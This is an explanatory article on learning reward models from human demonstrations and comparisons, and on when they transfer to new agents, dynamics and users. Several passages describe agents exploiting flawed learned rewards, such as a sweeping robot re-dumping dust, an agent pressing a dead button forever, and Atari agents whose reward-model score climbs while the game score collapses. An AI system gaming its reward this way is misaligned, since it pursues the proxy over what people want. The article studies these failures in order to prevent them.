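# Reward models that carry over to new agent behaviour, and representations that match what people care about

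## What is a reward model, and what should it generalise to?

A reward model is a function, learned from human input, that gives an agent's behaviour a numerical score, which should be higher for behaviour that people want more. Engineers use reward models to train robots, game-playing programs and language models by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives scores for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Errors in the reward model therefore affect what the agent learns to do. Some of these errors appear only when the agent behaves in ways absent from the reward model's training data.

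A robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that such a robot may have to weigh: how efficiently it moves, how the mug is oriented, and how far it stays from its user's possessions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated nearly this scene, with a person nearby and an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractors.

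The arm's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next movement from its sensor readings. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. (In the simulation by Merker and colleagues, a trajectory is a list of 21 waypoints, each with the arm's joint configuration and the positions and rotations of the joints.) A reward function assigns a number to states, actions or whole trajectories, and the number for a trajectory is usually the sum over its steps. The reward function defines what counts as a good carry, but not how to move the joints. Leike, Krueger and colleagues build their whole approach on this division between what to achieve and how to achieve it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

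A programmer could write the reward function by hand, but would tend to leave things out. Bobu and colleagues repeat the standard example of a sweeping robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. The robot's best policy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. For the mug, a reward that counts only distance from the laptop does not penalise an arm for holding the mug upside down. Researchers therefore want to learn the function from people, who can recognise a bad carry even if they could not have listed in advance everything that makes it bad.

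### Demonstrations and comparisons

One source of data is demonstration. A person guides the arm across the table a few times, and an algorithm infers a reward function from those movements. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as finding the reward that best explains an expert's observed behaviour, given a description of the environment without the reward. Most methods assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, or optimally with some noise. In the noisy case, the probability of a trajectory is assumed to grow exponentially with its reward. But real demonstrators attend to some things and neglect others. A person watching the laptop may bring the mug far too close to a bystander, and the algorithm will mistake this neglect for a preference. Even flawless demonstrations are consistent with several reward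 functions.

The other main source is pairwise comparison, which doesn't require people to do the task themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the version that most later work follows. A person watches two clips from the current policy's trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and the policy trains on the network's output as its reward. These steps run at the same time, so people keep receiving new clips as the policy improves. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to respond, and each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

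To get from choices to numbers, the method needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Write R(A) and R(B) for the total rewards of two trajectories. The probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Suppose that carry A, which goes around the laptop, has a total reward of 2 and carry B, which passes over it, has a total of 1. Since exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 is about 2.72, the model predicts that people choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both totals multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp 10, which cancels, so the prediction is still 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out for the reward models of language systems.

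The size of the gap between the totals does carry information. Totals of 20 and 10 would imply that practically everyone picks A every time. The model therefore treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference, which is questionable because people also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

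The missing constant can affect what the agent does. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether every time step carries an extra reward of +1. If the task ends when the mug reaches its place, a robot arm that earns an extra +1 per step collects more reward by moving slowly. Christiano and colleagues note that the data don't determine this constant, and they set the average learned reward to zero, a convention that doesn't depend on people's answers.

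Fitting the model then means adjusting its parameters until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that the result is a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measure.

### The representation and the function on top of it

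It helps to cut a reward model in two and write r = g(φ). Here φ is the representation, the set of features that the model computes from what the robot observes, and g turns those features into a single number. In the simplest case g is a weighted sum. Give the mug task two features, both on a scale from 0 to 1: clearance from the laptop (0 means directly over it) and uprightness of the mug (1 means level). Then

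r = w₁ × clearance + w₂ × uprightness.

Let the weights be w₁ = 2 for clearance and w₂ = 1 for uprightness, and for simplicity score each carry as a whole. Carry A has clearance 0.5 and a level mug, so its reward is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. Carry B goes over the laptop with a level mug, so its reward is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. These are the totals from the comparison above. Uprightness is the same in both carries and cancels out of the difference, so a person's choice between A and B can provide information about w₁ but not w₂. Learning how much people mind a tilted mug requires showing them a carry with a tilted mug.

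Large reward models have the same two parts. To build one that scores text, engineers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a linear projection from the last hidden layer to one number. The hidden layer is φ and the projection is g. φ may hold thousands of features, which nobody has chosen or named.

The split shows two ways a reward model can go wrong before anyone has collected much data. If φ contains uprightness but nothing about the laptop, carries A and B have identical features, so every g gives them the same score and no number of further comparisons would help. φ can also contain too much. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person who drags the arm away from a laptop. The same drag also moves the arm relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes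 its posture. A learner with all of these features can fit the correction and still put the weight on the wrong one. Roughly, an aligned representation makes the person's own features easy to recover and contains little else.

### Four kinds of generalisation

People often say that a reward model "generalises" without saying to what. It could generalise to at least four things, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

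At a minimum, a reward model should generalise to new trajectories from the same policy. The arm moves a little differently on each run, and the model has to score a new carry after people have compared several hundred earlier ones. If the comparisons were too few or careless, the model can misrank carries, for example by scoring one that passes 10 centimetres from the laptop above one that passes at 20. Checking the model against held-out data reveals these errors. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, to check each of their predictors.

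A new policy that optimises the reward is a much more severe test of the model. Training searches for trajectories with high scores, and it finds those the model overrates as readily as the good ones. Suppose the early policy never turned the wrist, so every carry people saw kept the mug level. The comparisons then held no information about tilt, and the model's score for a tipped mug is an accident of the fitting. If that score is favourable, the new policy takes a short route, well clear of the laptop, and spills coffee on the table. This can happen even if the model was perfectly accurate on held-out clips from the old policy.

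The obvious fix is to collect new comparisons from the new policy, and Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback online kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But in the training loop that *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes, the clips for comparison always come from the current policy, which starts out random. The finished reward model has therefore learned only from what one agent did during its training. Leike and colleagues say one advantage of reward modelling is that a more capable agent can replace the old one in the same set-up. Unless people keep giving feedback, this works only if the reward model is also accurate for an agent whose behaviour it has never scored.

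The dynamics may also change, meaning the probabilities of each next state after an action, for example because the mug is fuller or the wrist joint is looser. Dynamics matter to a reward model because they affect which features occur together. If slow carries on the old arm were always level, the model may have learned to reward slowness, and on an arm with a loose wrist it will reward a slow spill. Some authors include the starting arrangement in the dynamics, so that moving the laptop to the other end of the table also counts as a change. Ngui and colleagues tested this case in a scene where a cup that the arm did not need to avoid stood next to the laptop. When they learned only from movements of the arm, all of their models placed the penalty around the spot where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than tying it to the laptop. An arm using such a model steers around an empty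 patch of table and passes over the laptop in its new place. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) recommends that the person teach with the laptop in various positions if it will later stand somewhere new.

The last change is a new user, who owns an old laptop, does not much care about it, and wants the coffee hot. If this person judges carries by the same features as the first user, φ can stay the same and only the weights in g need refitting, which may take only a few comparisons. If the new user minds something that φ lacks, such as coffee passing over a sleeping cat, the representation has to expand to include it. The model may be entirely right about the first user, and more data from that person would only reinforce behaviour that is wrong for the new one. Much of the literature sets this problem aside. Leike and colleagues say that they consider a single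 agent and a single user, and that whose preferences should count is outside their scope.

In all these failures, the reward model gives a wrong number. Goal misgeneralisation, as defined in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), happens when the reward was correct throughout training but the policy still competently pursues some other goal in a new situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

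### Why learn a reward instead of copying the behaviour?

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to use demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator's actions without inferring their purpose. The classical argument for learning a reward instead comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2000 that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi explain that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a copied policy useless, with no straightforward way to revise it. The reward remains valid, so the agent can use it to work out a new policy. For example, copied arm movements may spill a fuller mug, but a reward for keeping the mug level and clear of the laptop applies to any mug.

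The argument is sound for the true reward, but whether it holds for a learned reward is an empirical question. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says only that learned rewards can "potentially" generalise across robot platforms. Bobu and colleagues expect reward learning to generalise better than imitation, but it requires an assumed model of the human and a large amount of data.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compared copying an expert's policy with learning a reward in small artificial worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 expert trajectories and was tested under 1,000 unseen dynamics. The paper measured regret, the true reward lost by following the resulting policy instead of the best one, in the worst of these tests. A policy cloned in a single world had a regret of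 0.15. A reward learned in a single world, with a new policy trained on it for each test, did slightly worse at 0.18. Rewards learned from demonstrations across ten worlds had a regret of only about 0.03.

That was the more favourable result for varied training. With ten worlds that differed from one another unevenly, cloning lost 0.20 and the single-world reward lost 0.24. A reward learned by cycling through the ten worlds also lost 0.20, and the loss fell to 0.13 only when the learner deliberately chose where to ask for demonstrations. This is a hard test, because Villin and colleagues built both collections so that rewards would transfer poorly between at least some of the worlds. When all ten worlds revealed the same information about the reward, all the methods, including cloning, performed about equally well on them. A reward learned in one world had no advantage over a copied policy,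 even though the experts were simulated and followed the optimal policy for a known reward, without human mistakes.

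## When does a reward learned from demonstrations hold in a new environment?

When Villin and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations in a single world, the methods stopped improving as they received more demonstrations. The problem is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A constant reward is a trivial example, because it makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. In a less trivial example, a person who carries a mug around the left side of a laptop may be protecting the laptop or avoiding someone who sits on the right.

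*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that how much of the reward remains undetermined, even with unlimited demonstrations, depends on how the demonstrator acts. An optimal demonstrator leaves the most undetermined, since any reward with the same best actions fits. Noisy demonstrations narrow the reward down further, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how little reward it loses. The paper treats two models of noisy demonstrators. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value. In the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator values randomness in its choices as well as reward. Under both models, potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only kinds of change to the reward that leave the demonstrator's behaviour the same.

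### Two ways to change a reward without changing behaviour

An agent receives reward r(s,a,s′) when it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

Potential shaping attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds a difference of potentials to every step:

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

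The agent gains γΦ(s′) on arriving in s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to γΦ(s′) and the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, the terms add up to −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

S′-redistribution changes how the reward is spread over the possible next states, but keeps its expected value under the training dynamics. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ differ in this way if, for every state s and action a,

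E[r₁(s,a,s′)] = E[r₂(s,a,s′)],

where E averages over the next states s′ that the training dynamics produce. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door three times in four. A reward of 1.2 for a press that works and 0 for one that fails averages 0.9 per press, and so does a flat reward of 0.9 for every press. No policy gains or loses on average from the switch, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two. If a next state never occurs in training, its reward can be anything at all.

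### The button and the door

In this case, the button always works. An agent stands in front of a closed door with the goal behind it. It can press the button and walk through, which takes two steps, or go around by a corridor, which takes four. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A learner observes an expert press the button and walk through, and attributes the reward to the button press.

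| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button, door opens | 0 | 0.9 |
| Walk through the door to the goal | 1 | 0 |
| Last step of the corridor to the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Press the button, door stays shut | 0 | 0.9 |

Potential shaping accounts for the first three rows. If Φ is 1 in the state where the door is open and 0 in every other state, the press earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the walk through the door earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. In the last row, shaping alone would give 0, because the door stays shut and Φ stays 0. But a press that leaves the door shut never happens in training, so S′-redistribution allows any reward for it. A learner whose reward for the press doesn't depend on the result will assign 0.9 here too.

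When the button works, the two rewards give each route the same value. The route through the door is worth 0.9, because the true reward gives 1 at the second step, discounted to 0.9, and the learned reward gives 0.9 immediately. The corridor is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. The best policy under either reward is to press the button, and even a noisy expert would choose the corridor equally often under both.

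Then someone disconnects the button. Under the true reward, the agent should take the corridor. But the learned reward lets it stand at the door and press the button forever without reaching the goal, collecting 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9.

Shaping did no harm in this example as long as the reward for a press depended on whether the door opened. But many reward models score only the state and the action. If such a model contains shaping, the shaping has to use the average of Φ over the next states in training:

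r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

That average depends on the training dynamics, so when the dynamics change, the agent gains one amount when it enters a state and loses a different amount when it leaves.

### No guarantee from one environment

Skalse and Abate show that if the demonstrator follows one of the two noisy models, every reward that fits the data ranks all policies correctly in the training environment.

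They prove the opposite for new dynamics. Their theorem applies to any model of the demonstrator in which S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, which includes all three standard models. Under such a model, demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward in an environment with different dynamics. This holds even if the two environments differ in only one state, and even with unlimited data and a perfectly accurate model of the demonstrator.

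Skalse and Abate also show that even a small change in dynamics can do a lot of damage. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring harmless changes such as shaping. Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be at distance 1 under the new dynamics, however close these are to the old ones.

Their example is an agent on a grid with a slippery floor. The action "right" moves it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other actions slip in the same way. For instance, one reward could give 1 for any move that goes at least partly right, −1 for any move that goes at least partly left, and 0 for straight up or down. Another could give −1 for a move straight right and 2 for either diagonal on the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, "right" averages (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 under the second reward, the same as under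 the first, and the two also agree on the other actions. On a dry floor the agent never slips, so the second reward favours going left.

The trick also works on a floor that is only slightly slippery, but it needs larger numbers. If the agent slipped one time in a hundred, a reward of −1 for the straight move and 199 for a slip would still average 1. Hardly anyone would expect a person to have such a reward. The obvious objection to the theorem is therefore that it concerns the worst reward that fits the demonstrations, which a sensible learner may never pick. Skalse and Abate partly accept this objection. They note that if the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple rewards, a guarantee that holds among simple rewards would hold with high probability. But simplicity doesn't settle the button case, because "press the button" is about as simple as "reach the goal".

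A second theorem concerns the discount factor. It assumes that potential shaping leaves the modelled demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, which is again true of all three models, and that in at least one state the choice of action affects what happens next. Under these assumptions, a reward learned from a demonstrator with one discount factor isn't guaranteed to give the right optimal policies for an agent with a different one. The worst case is again as bad as possible, however close the two factors are.

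Suppose an agent can reach a goal directly or through a middle state, and the detour is truly worth 1 more. Shaping with Φ = 100 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere, computed at γ = 0.9, adds 90 when the agent enters the middle state and subtracts 100 when it leaves. After discounting, the loss counts as 90, so it cancels the gain. If we then train a new policy on the same rewards at γ = 0.95, the loss counts as 95. The shaping now makes the detour look 5 worse, which outweighs its true advantage, so the agent goes directly to the goal.

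This matters in practice because, as Skalse and Abate point out, engineers tend to choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value was used to produce a given policy. They also show that if a learner assumes the wrong γ or the wrong dynamics for the demonstrator, the reward it learns is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies, even in the original environment.

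### Rewards on states alone

One solution is to learn a reward that depends only on states, not on actions. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL; Fu and colleagues, 2017) can do this. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from that of the current policy, and the policy trains on a reward taken from the discriminator. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the discriminator's output as exp R / (exp R + π), where R is the reward and π is the probability that the policy gives to its action. A second network supplies a shaping term during training, but only the reward network is used in the new environment. Fu and colleagues found that state-only rewards generalised better than rewards that also depended on actions.

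The button example suggests why. Pressing a dead button leaves the door shut and the state unchanged, so a reward function that depends only on the state can't give the agent extra reward for pressing it.

Restricting the learned reward to states works only if the true reward also depends only on the state. If people care how much effort an action takes, no reward on states alone will be right. The training data must also cover the relevant states. Suppose the agent's sensors record whether the button is down. In training, "button down" and "door open" always occur together, so a reward on states can credit either one. When the button is disconnected, the agent reaches a state it has never seen, with the button down and the door shut, and the demonstrations provide no information about that state's value.

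The agent's actions must also affect which state it reaches. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a world with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. The expert's reward depends only on the state and is 1 in state 1. A learner could infer a different state-only reward, −1 in state 1, and still fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, because the expert's actions had no effect on where it ended up.

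### Demonstrations from two environments

The other solution is to observe experts with the same reward in environments with different dynamics. In a second building, where the button doesn't work, the expert takes the corridor. If pressing the button were itself rewarded, the expert would stand and press it, so the demonstration rules that reward out.

For rewards of the form r(s,a) there is an exact test of whether two environments are enough, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit to Rolland and colleagues (2022). With one noisy expert, the reward is known up to shaping. Each choice of potentials Φ gives one change to the reward that the expert's behaviour can't expose, and together these changes form a linear space. A second expert has another such space, and only changes that lie in both spaces stay hidden. Adding the same constant to every reward always lies in both, and is harmless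 here because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider tasks that never end. Nothing else stays hidden exactly when

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Here |S| is the number of states, and P⁰ and P¹ are the transition probability matrices for the two environments, with one row for each state-action pair. E is a matrix of the same shape that picks out the current state. The combined matrix has 2|S| columns and the shared constant always reduces the rank by one, so the required rank, 2|S| − 1, is the highest possible. The condition matters because the same two researchers had shown earlier that knowing the reward up to a constant is necessary and sufficient for exact transfer across any set of dynamics that allows some variation in every direction.

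The test's weakness is that it assumes complete knowledge of both experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second environment to their two-state world. In it, the agent lands in state 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action taken in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but the reversed reward still makes both experts almost optimal. Their shortfall is of the order of β, which a finite set of demonstrations may not reveal. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, an agent with the reversed reward tends to leave, which is the worst thing it could do there.

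Transfer depends on how different the two environments are, which a yes-or-no condition can't express. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles to measure how closely the two linear spaces of hidden changes line up. Both spaces contain the constant, so one angle is always zero. If the next angle is large, any other change hidden by one expert's behaviour shows up clearly in the other's. If it is close to zero, as with a tiny β, the second expert adds almost no information. They prove that two experts in sufficiently different environments are enough for approximate transfer to any dynamics, provided the learned reward makes both experts close enough to optimal. They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert can transfer to dynamics near those of training.

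This last result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that even the smallest change in dynamics removes any guarantee, because the two use different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards r(s,a), which ignore the next state, and draw them from a bounded set. This rules out a reward of 199 for a rare slip, because the reward can't depend on the slip and can't be arbitrarily large. With bounded rewards, a slight change in dynamics can make only a slight difference to the hidden part. Someone who knows the rough scale of a person's preferences and expects a slightly looser wrist joint is closer to this setting. The result gives no such assurance for a disconnected button, which is a large change.

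### Choosing where to ask for the next demonstration

If varied environments make rewards transfer, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Demonstrations take human time, whereas a laboratory can often change an object's weight or position easily. Villin and colleagues give a procedure for choosing environments. The learner has a fixed list of environments that differ in their dynamics. In each round it selects one, and the expert provides one or more trajectories there.

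The procedure starts with a warm-up in which the learner cycles through the whole list of environments, always picking the one it has used least. This may waste demonstrations, but the learner cannot yet tell which environments are informative, because that depends on the reward it is trying to learn.

After the warm-up, the learner fits a reward to all the trajectories so far. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the mug example, and the learner looks for weights under which the expert's behaviour scores as close as possible to the best attainable. It leaves out any direction in the space of weights that the given environment provides no information about, so that noise in the data doesn't affect the estimate in that direction.

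Next it works out how much information each environment on the list would add. If a slight change to the weights in some direction changes the best policy in an environment a lot, demonstrations from that environment carry a lot of information about that direction. If the policy doesn't change at all, they carry none, which is the case for shaping and for rewards in states that nobody can reach. The learner adds up the information it has already collected in each direction and computes an information gain for every environment, which is large when the environment is informative about directions it has little information about so far. It selects the environment with the largest gain for the next demonstration, refits the weights and repeats until the budget runs out. If all the demonstrations so far came from environments with working buttons, an environment with a dead button would have a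 high gain.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theory's bound on regret in the worst environment on the list is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The bound depends on how many directions in the reward the environments can jointly inform, not on how many environments are on the list, which affects only the length of the warm-up. The bound for simple rotation grows with the length of the list, because the learner keeps returning to environments that provide no new information. The theory's result holds with high probability, provided the warm-up takes no more than half the budget and the learner doesn't ask for too many trajectories at a time.

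For an environment that isn't on the list of training environments, the bound has a second term. This term is a bias from directions that matter in the new environment but couldn't be learned in any of the training environments. Reducing it takes a better list, not more demonstrations. If every environment on the list has a working button, choosing cleverly among them won't help.

In the main experimental result, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than rotation. The experiment used 100 small mazes, each with 49 squares, random walls, the same starting point and the same three goals of different value. Active choice needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case regret that rotation reached with 100. But this version had no warm-up, and the proof covers only the version with one. That version used a third of its budget for warm-up and caught up after about 60 trajectories.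 Villin and colleagues take this as a sign that their warm-up is too cautious, which is plausible.

The learner often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. When walls cut off all the goals but leave the rest of the maze open, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the ordinary squares. A person choosing demonstrations by hand would probably have thrown those mazes out.

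How much active choice helps depends on the list of environments. When ten randomly generated worlds all differed from one another to a similar degree, it picked them about equally often, much as rotation does. It had an advantage on uneven lists, where it concentrated on worlds typical of the rest and on one very unlike them. An earlier method by Buening and colleagues, which also selects environments adaptively, had a worst-case regret of 0.17 in the unseen worlds, compared with 0.13 for active choice without the warm-up. Buening's method is also slower because it trains policies for every environment on the list in each round, while active choice reuses policies it has already computed.

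All of this assumes that the learner knows the features and needs only their weights. In the experiments, every state and every action had its own feature, which is possible with 20 or 49 states but not for a robot arm with a camera. Learning the features is a separate problem. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, but have not tested it. The method also assumes that the expert is noisy to a known degree. They show that a mistake about this adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed ideal.

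### A reward also has to guide learning

The theorems compare the best policies under two rewards and assume that the agent will find them. In practice, an agent has to learn its policy by trial and error, and a reward can be highest in the right place without guiding the agent there. Szot and colleagues criticized AIRL and related methods on this point.

AIRL and other methods with a maximum-entropy objective raise the reward of the expert's trajectories relative to those of the current policy. A reward that is high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else satisfies this objective well, but it gives little guidance to an agent that starts elsewhere.

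BC-IRL, a method from Szot and colleagues, evaluates a reward by how closely a policy trained on it matches the expert. In an inner loop, the policy takes a training step on the current reward. In an outer loop, the algorithm computes the behaviour-cloning error, which is the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states. It then traces this error back through the policy's training step and adjusts the reward so that the next policy will match the expert better. The error changes only the reward, and the policy still learns by reinforcement learning. Because the policy explores during training, the reward has to be useful in states that no demonstration visited.

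The first test of BC-IRL used a point that moves in a plane towards a central goal, with four demonstrations. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four demonstrated paths and low between them, while BC-IRL learned a roughly bowl-shaped reward centred on the goal. New policies, trained from scratch from unfamiliar starting positions, ended at an average squared distance from the goal of 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, though AIRL's result varied a great deal between runs. With three times as much training, the policy using AIRL's reward reached 0.08. This suggests that AIRL's reward had the goal in roughly the right place, and that most of its failure came from guiding new policies there poorly.

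In the harder test, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to bring its hand to within 10 centimetres of a target. Both methods learned from 100 demonstrations with targets in a cube 20 centimetres wide. On such targets, BC-IRL succeeded 100% of the time and AIRL 96%. Szot and colleagues then widened the cube. For each method, they compared training a new policy on the learned reward in the larger cube with keeping the old policy unchanged.

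| Width of the target region | BC-IRL, new policy on learned reward | AIRL, new policy on learned reward | BC-IRL, old policy | AIRL, old policy | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 35% |

At 40 centimetres, transferring the reward works much better than transferring the policy for both methods. Part of the difference comes from practice, because the new policy trains in the new setting and the old one does not. A robot that can't practise safely where it will work would not get this benefit.

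At 55 centimetres, a new policy trained on BC-IRL's reward still does better than the old policy, although its 76% success rate comes from three runs with a spread of 16 points. With AIRL, the old policy did better, succeeding 38% of the time against 34% for a new policy trained on the learned reward. The gap grew to 42% against 34% when Szot and colleagues removed the original region from the test, so that every start and target was unfamiliar. AIRL's reward depended only on the state, as the theory recommends, and only the starting positions and targets differed from training, while the arm and its joints stayed the same.

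## Why can a reward model that trained one agent well mislead the next?

Rewards learned from comparisons can fail for new policies, as AIRL's reward did, and the usual training loop hides the problem. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, the agent training on it drifts towards that behaviour, which then appears in the clips that people compare. They judge it worse than the alternatives, and the next update lowers its score. But this corrects the model only for behaviour that the first agent happened to show during training.

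A new agent that starts with random weights tries different behaviours as it learns. If it finds one that the reward model overrates and the first agent never tried, nobody corrects the rating.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that a reward model that trained one agent well could mislead the next. They trained agents and reward models together on nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Then they froze the reward model from a successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a complete reward model from the start, in no game did it score significantly better than the agents that had trained alongside a changing model, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it scored much worse. In those three games the reward model's score climbed while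 the game score collapsed, which language model researchers call overoptimisation. Joint training also produced temporary dips of this kind, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model.

### A better first agent and a worse second one

This was a side experiment, and it left open what makes such failures more or less likely. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* takes up that question. The researchers use the name "sampler" for the agent that trains alongside the reward model, because its behaviour supplies the clips for comparison. Once the reward model is complete, they freeze it, use it to train a new agent (the "relearner") from random initial weights, and measure how much true reward the relearner earns. In their main experiment, the relearner uses the same training algorithm and settings as the sampler.

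That experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forward. The true reward is essentially forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program answered the comparisons by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model with this true reward, so the labels matched the reward model's assumptions exactly. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each amount of sampler training, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each, for a total of 50 relearning runs.

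Samplers (the original agents) performed better with more training, but relearners (new agents trained on the samplers' reward models) performed worse. An engineer who judged the reward models by how well their samplers performed would have picked the ones that were worst at training new agents.

With 8 million steps, the sampler spent most of the experiment running well, so most comparisons were between two clips of good running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. The researchers suspect that the 8-million-step dataset makes the reward model overfit to good running and leaves it with little information about the transition from flailing to running, which an untrained agent has to get through. They did not test this hypothesis, for example by mixing early clips back into the later data.

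An agent trained from scratch on a learned reward can fail in two ways. The reward may rank some bad behaviour above good running, or it may rank them correctly but give a beginner no useful guidance, as AIRL's reward did. True returns alone don't distinguish these failures. To tell them apart, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used the learned reward to score both the new policy and a policy trained on the true reward. They ran this check on HalfCheetah too, with comparisons from a fixed dataset. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward gave the policy trained on it the higher score, 1,608 to 1,101, although that policy's true return was only 1,627, against 3,447 for the other. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward correctly gave the policy trained on the true reward the higher score, 816 to 191,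 but training on the learned reward failed to find a policy that good and reached a true return of only 1,237.

Better samplers did not always lead to worse relearners. In a grid world of 10 by 10 cells, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* found that relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and that extra sampler training did not significantly harm them. The researchers suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy in every round or explores too little for reward learning to work, so damage cannot build up gradually.

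Anyone who wants to switch to a stronger algorithm or a different network needs the reward function itself to be right. The researchers agree that keeping the sampler and discarding the reward model may be fine for someone who only needs a passable policy in the exact training environment. But they argue that such a method learns a policy and uses the reward function as a training aid.

### Averaging several reward models

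A second experiment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* shows the other kind of failure, in which the learned reward is high in the wrong place. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid, split into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers soon learn to stay there, so the comparisons include little data from the outside room, and the reward network may give a cell there a very high score by accident.

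The world was small enough for the researchers to compute a near-optimal policy for the learned reward without trial and error, so poor guidance can't explain a failure here. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The researchers then trained five networks on different random resamplings of the comparisons, put their outputs on a common scale and used the average as the reward. With this ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with or without the ensemble, so the benefit showed up only in relearning.

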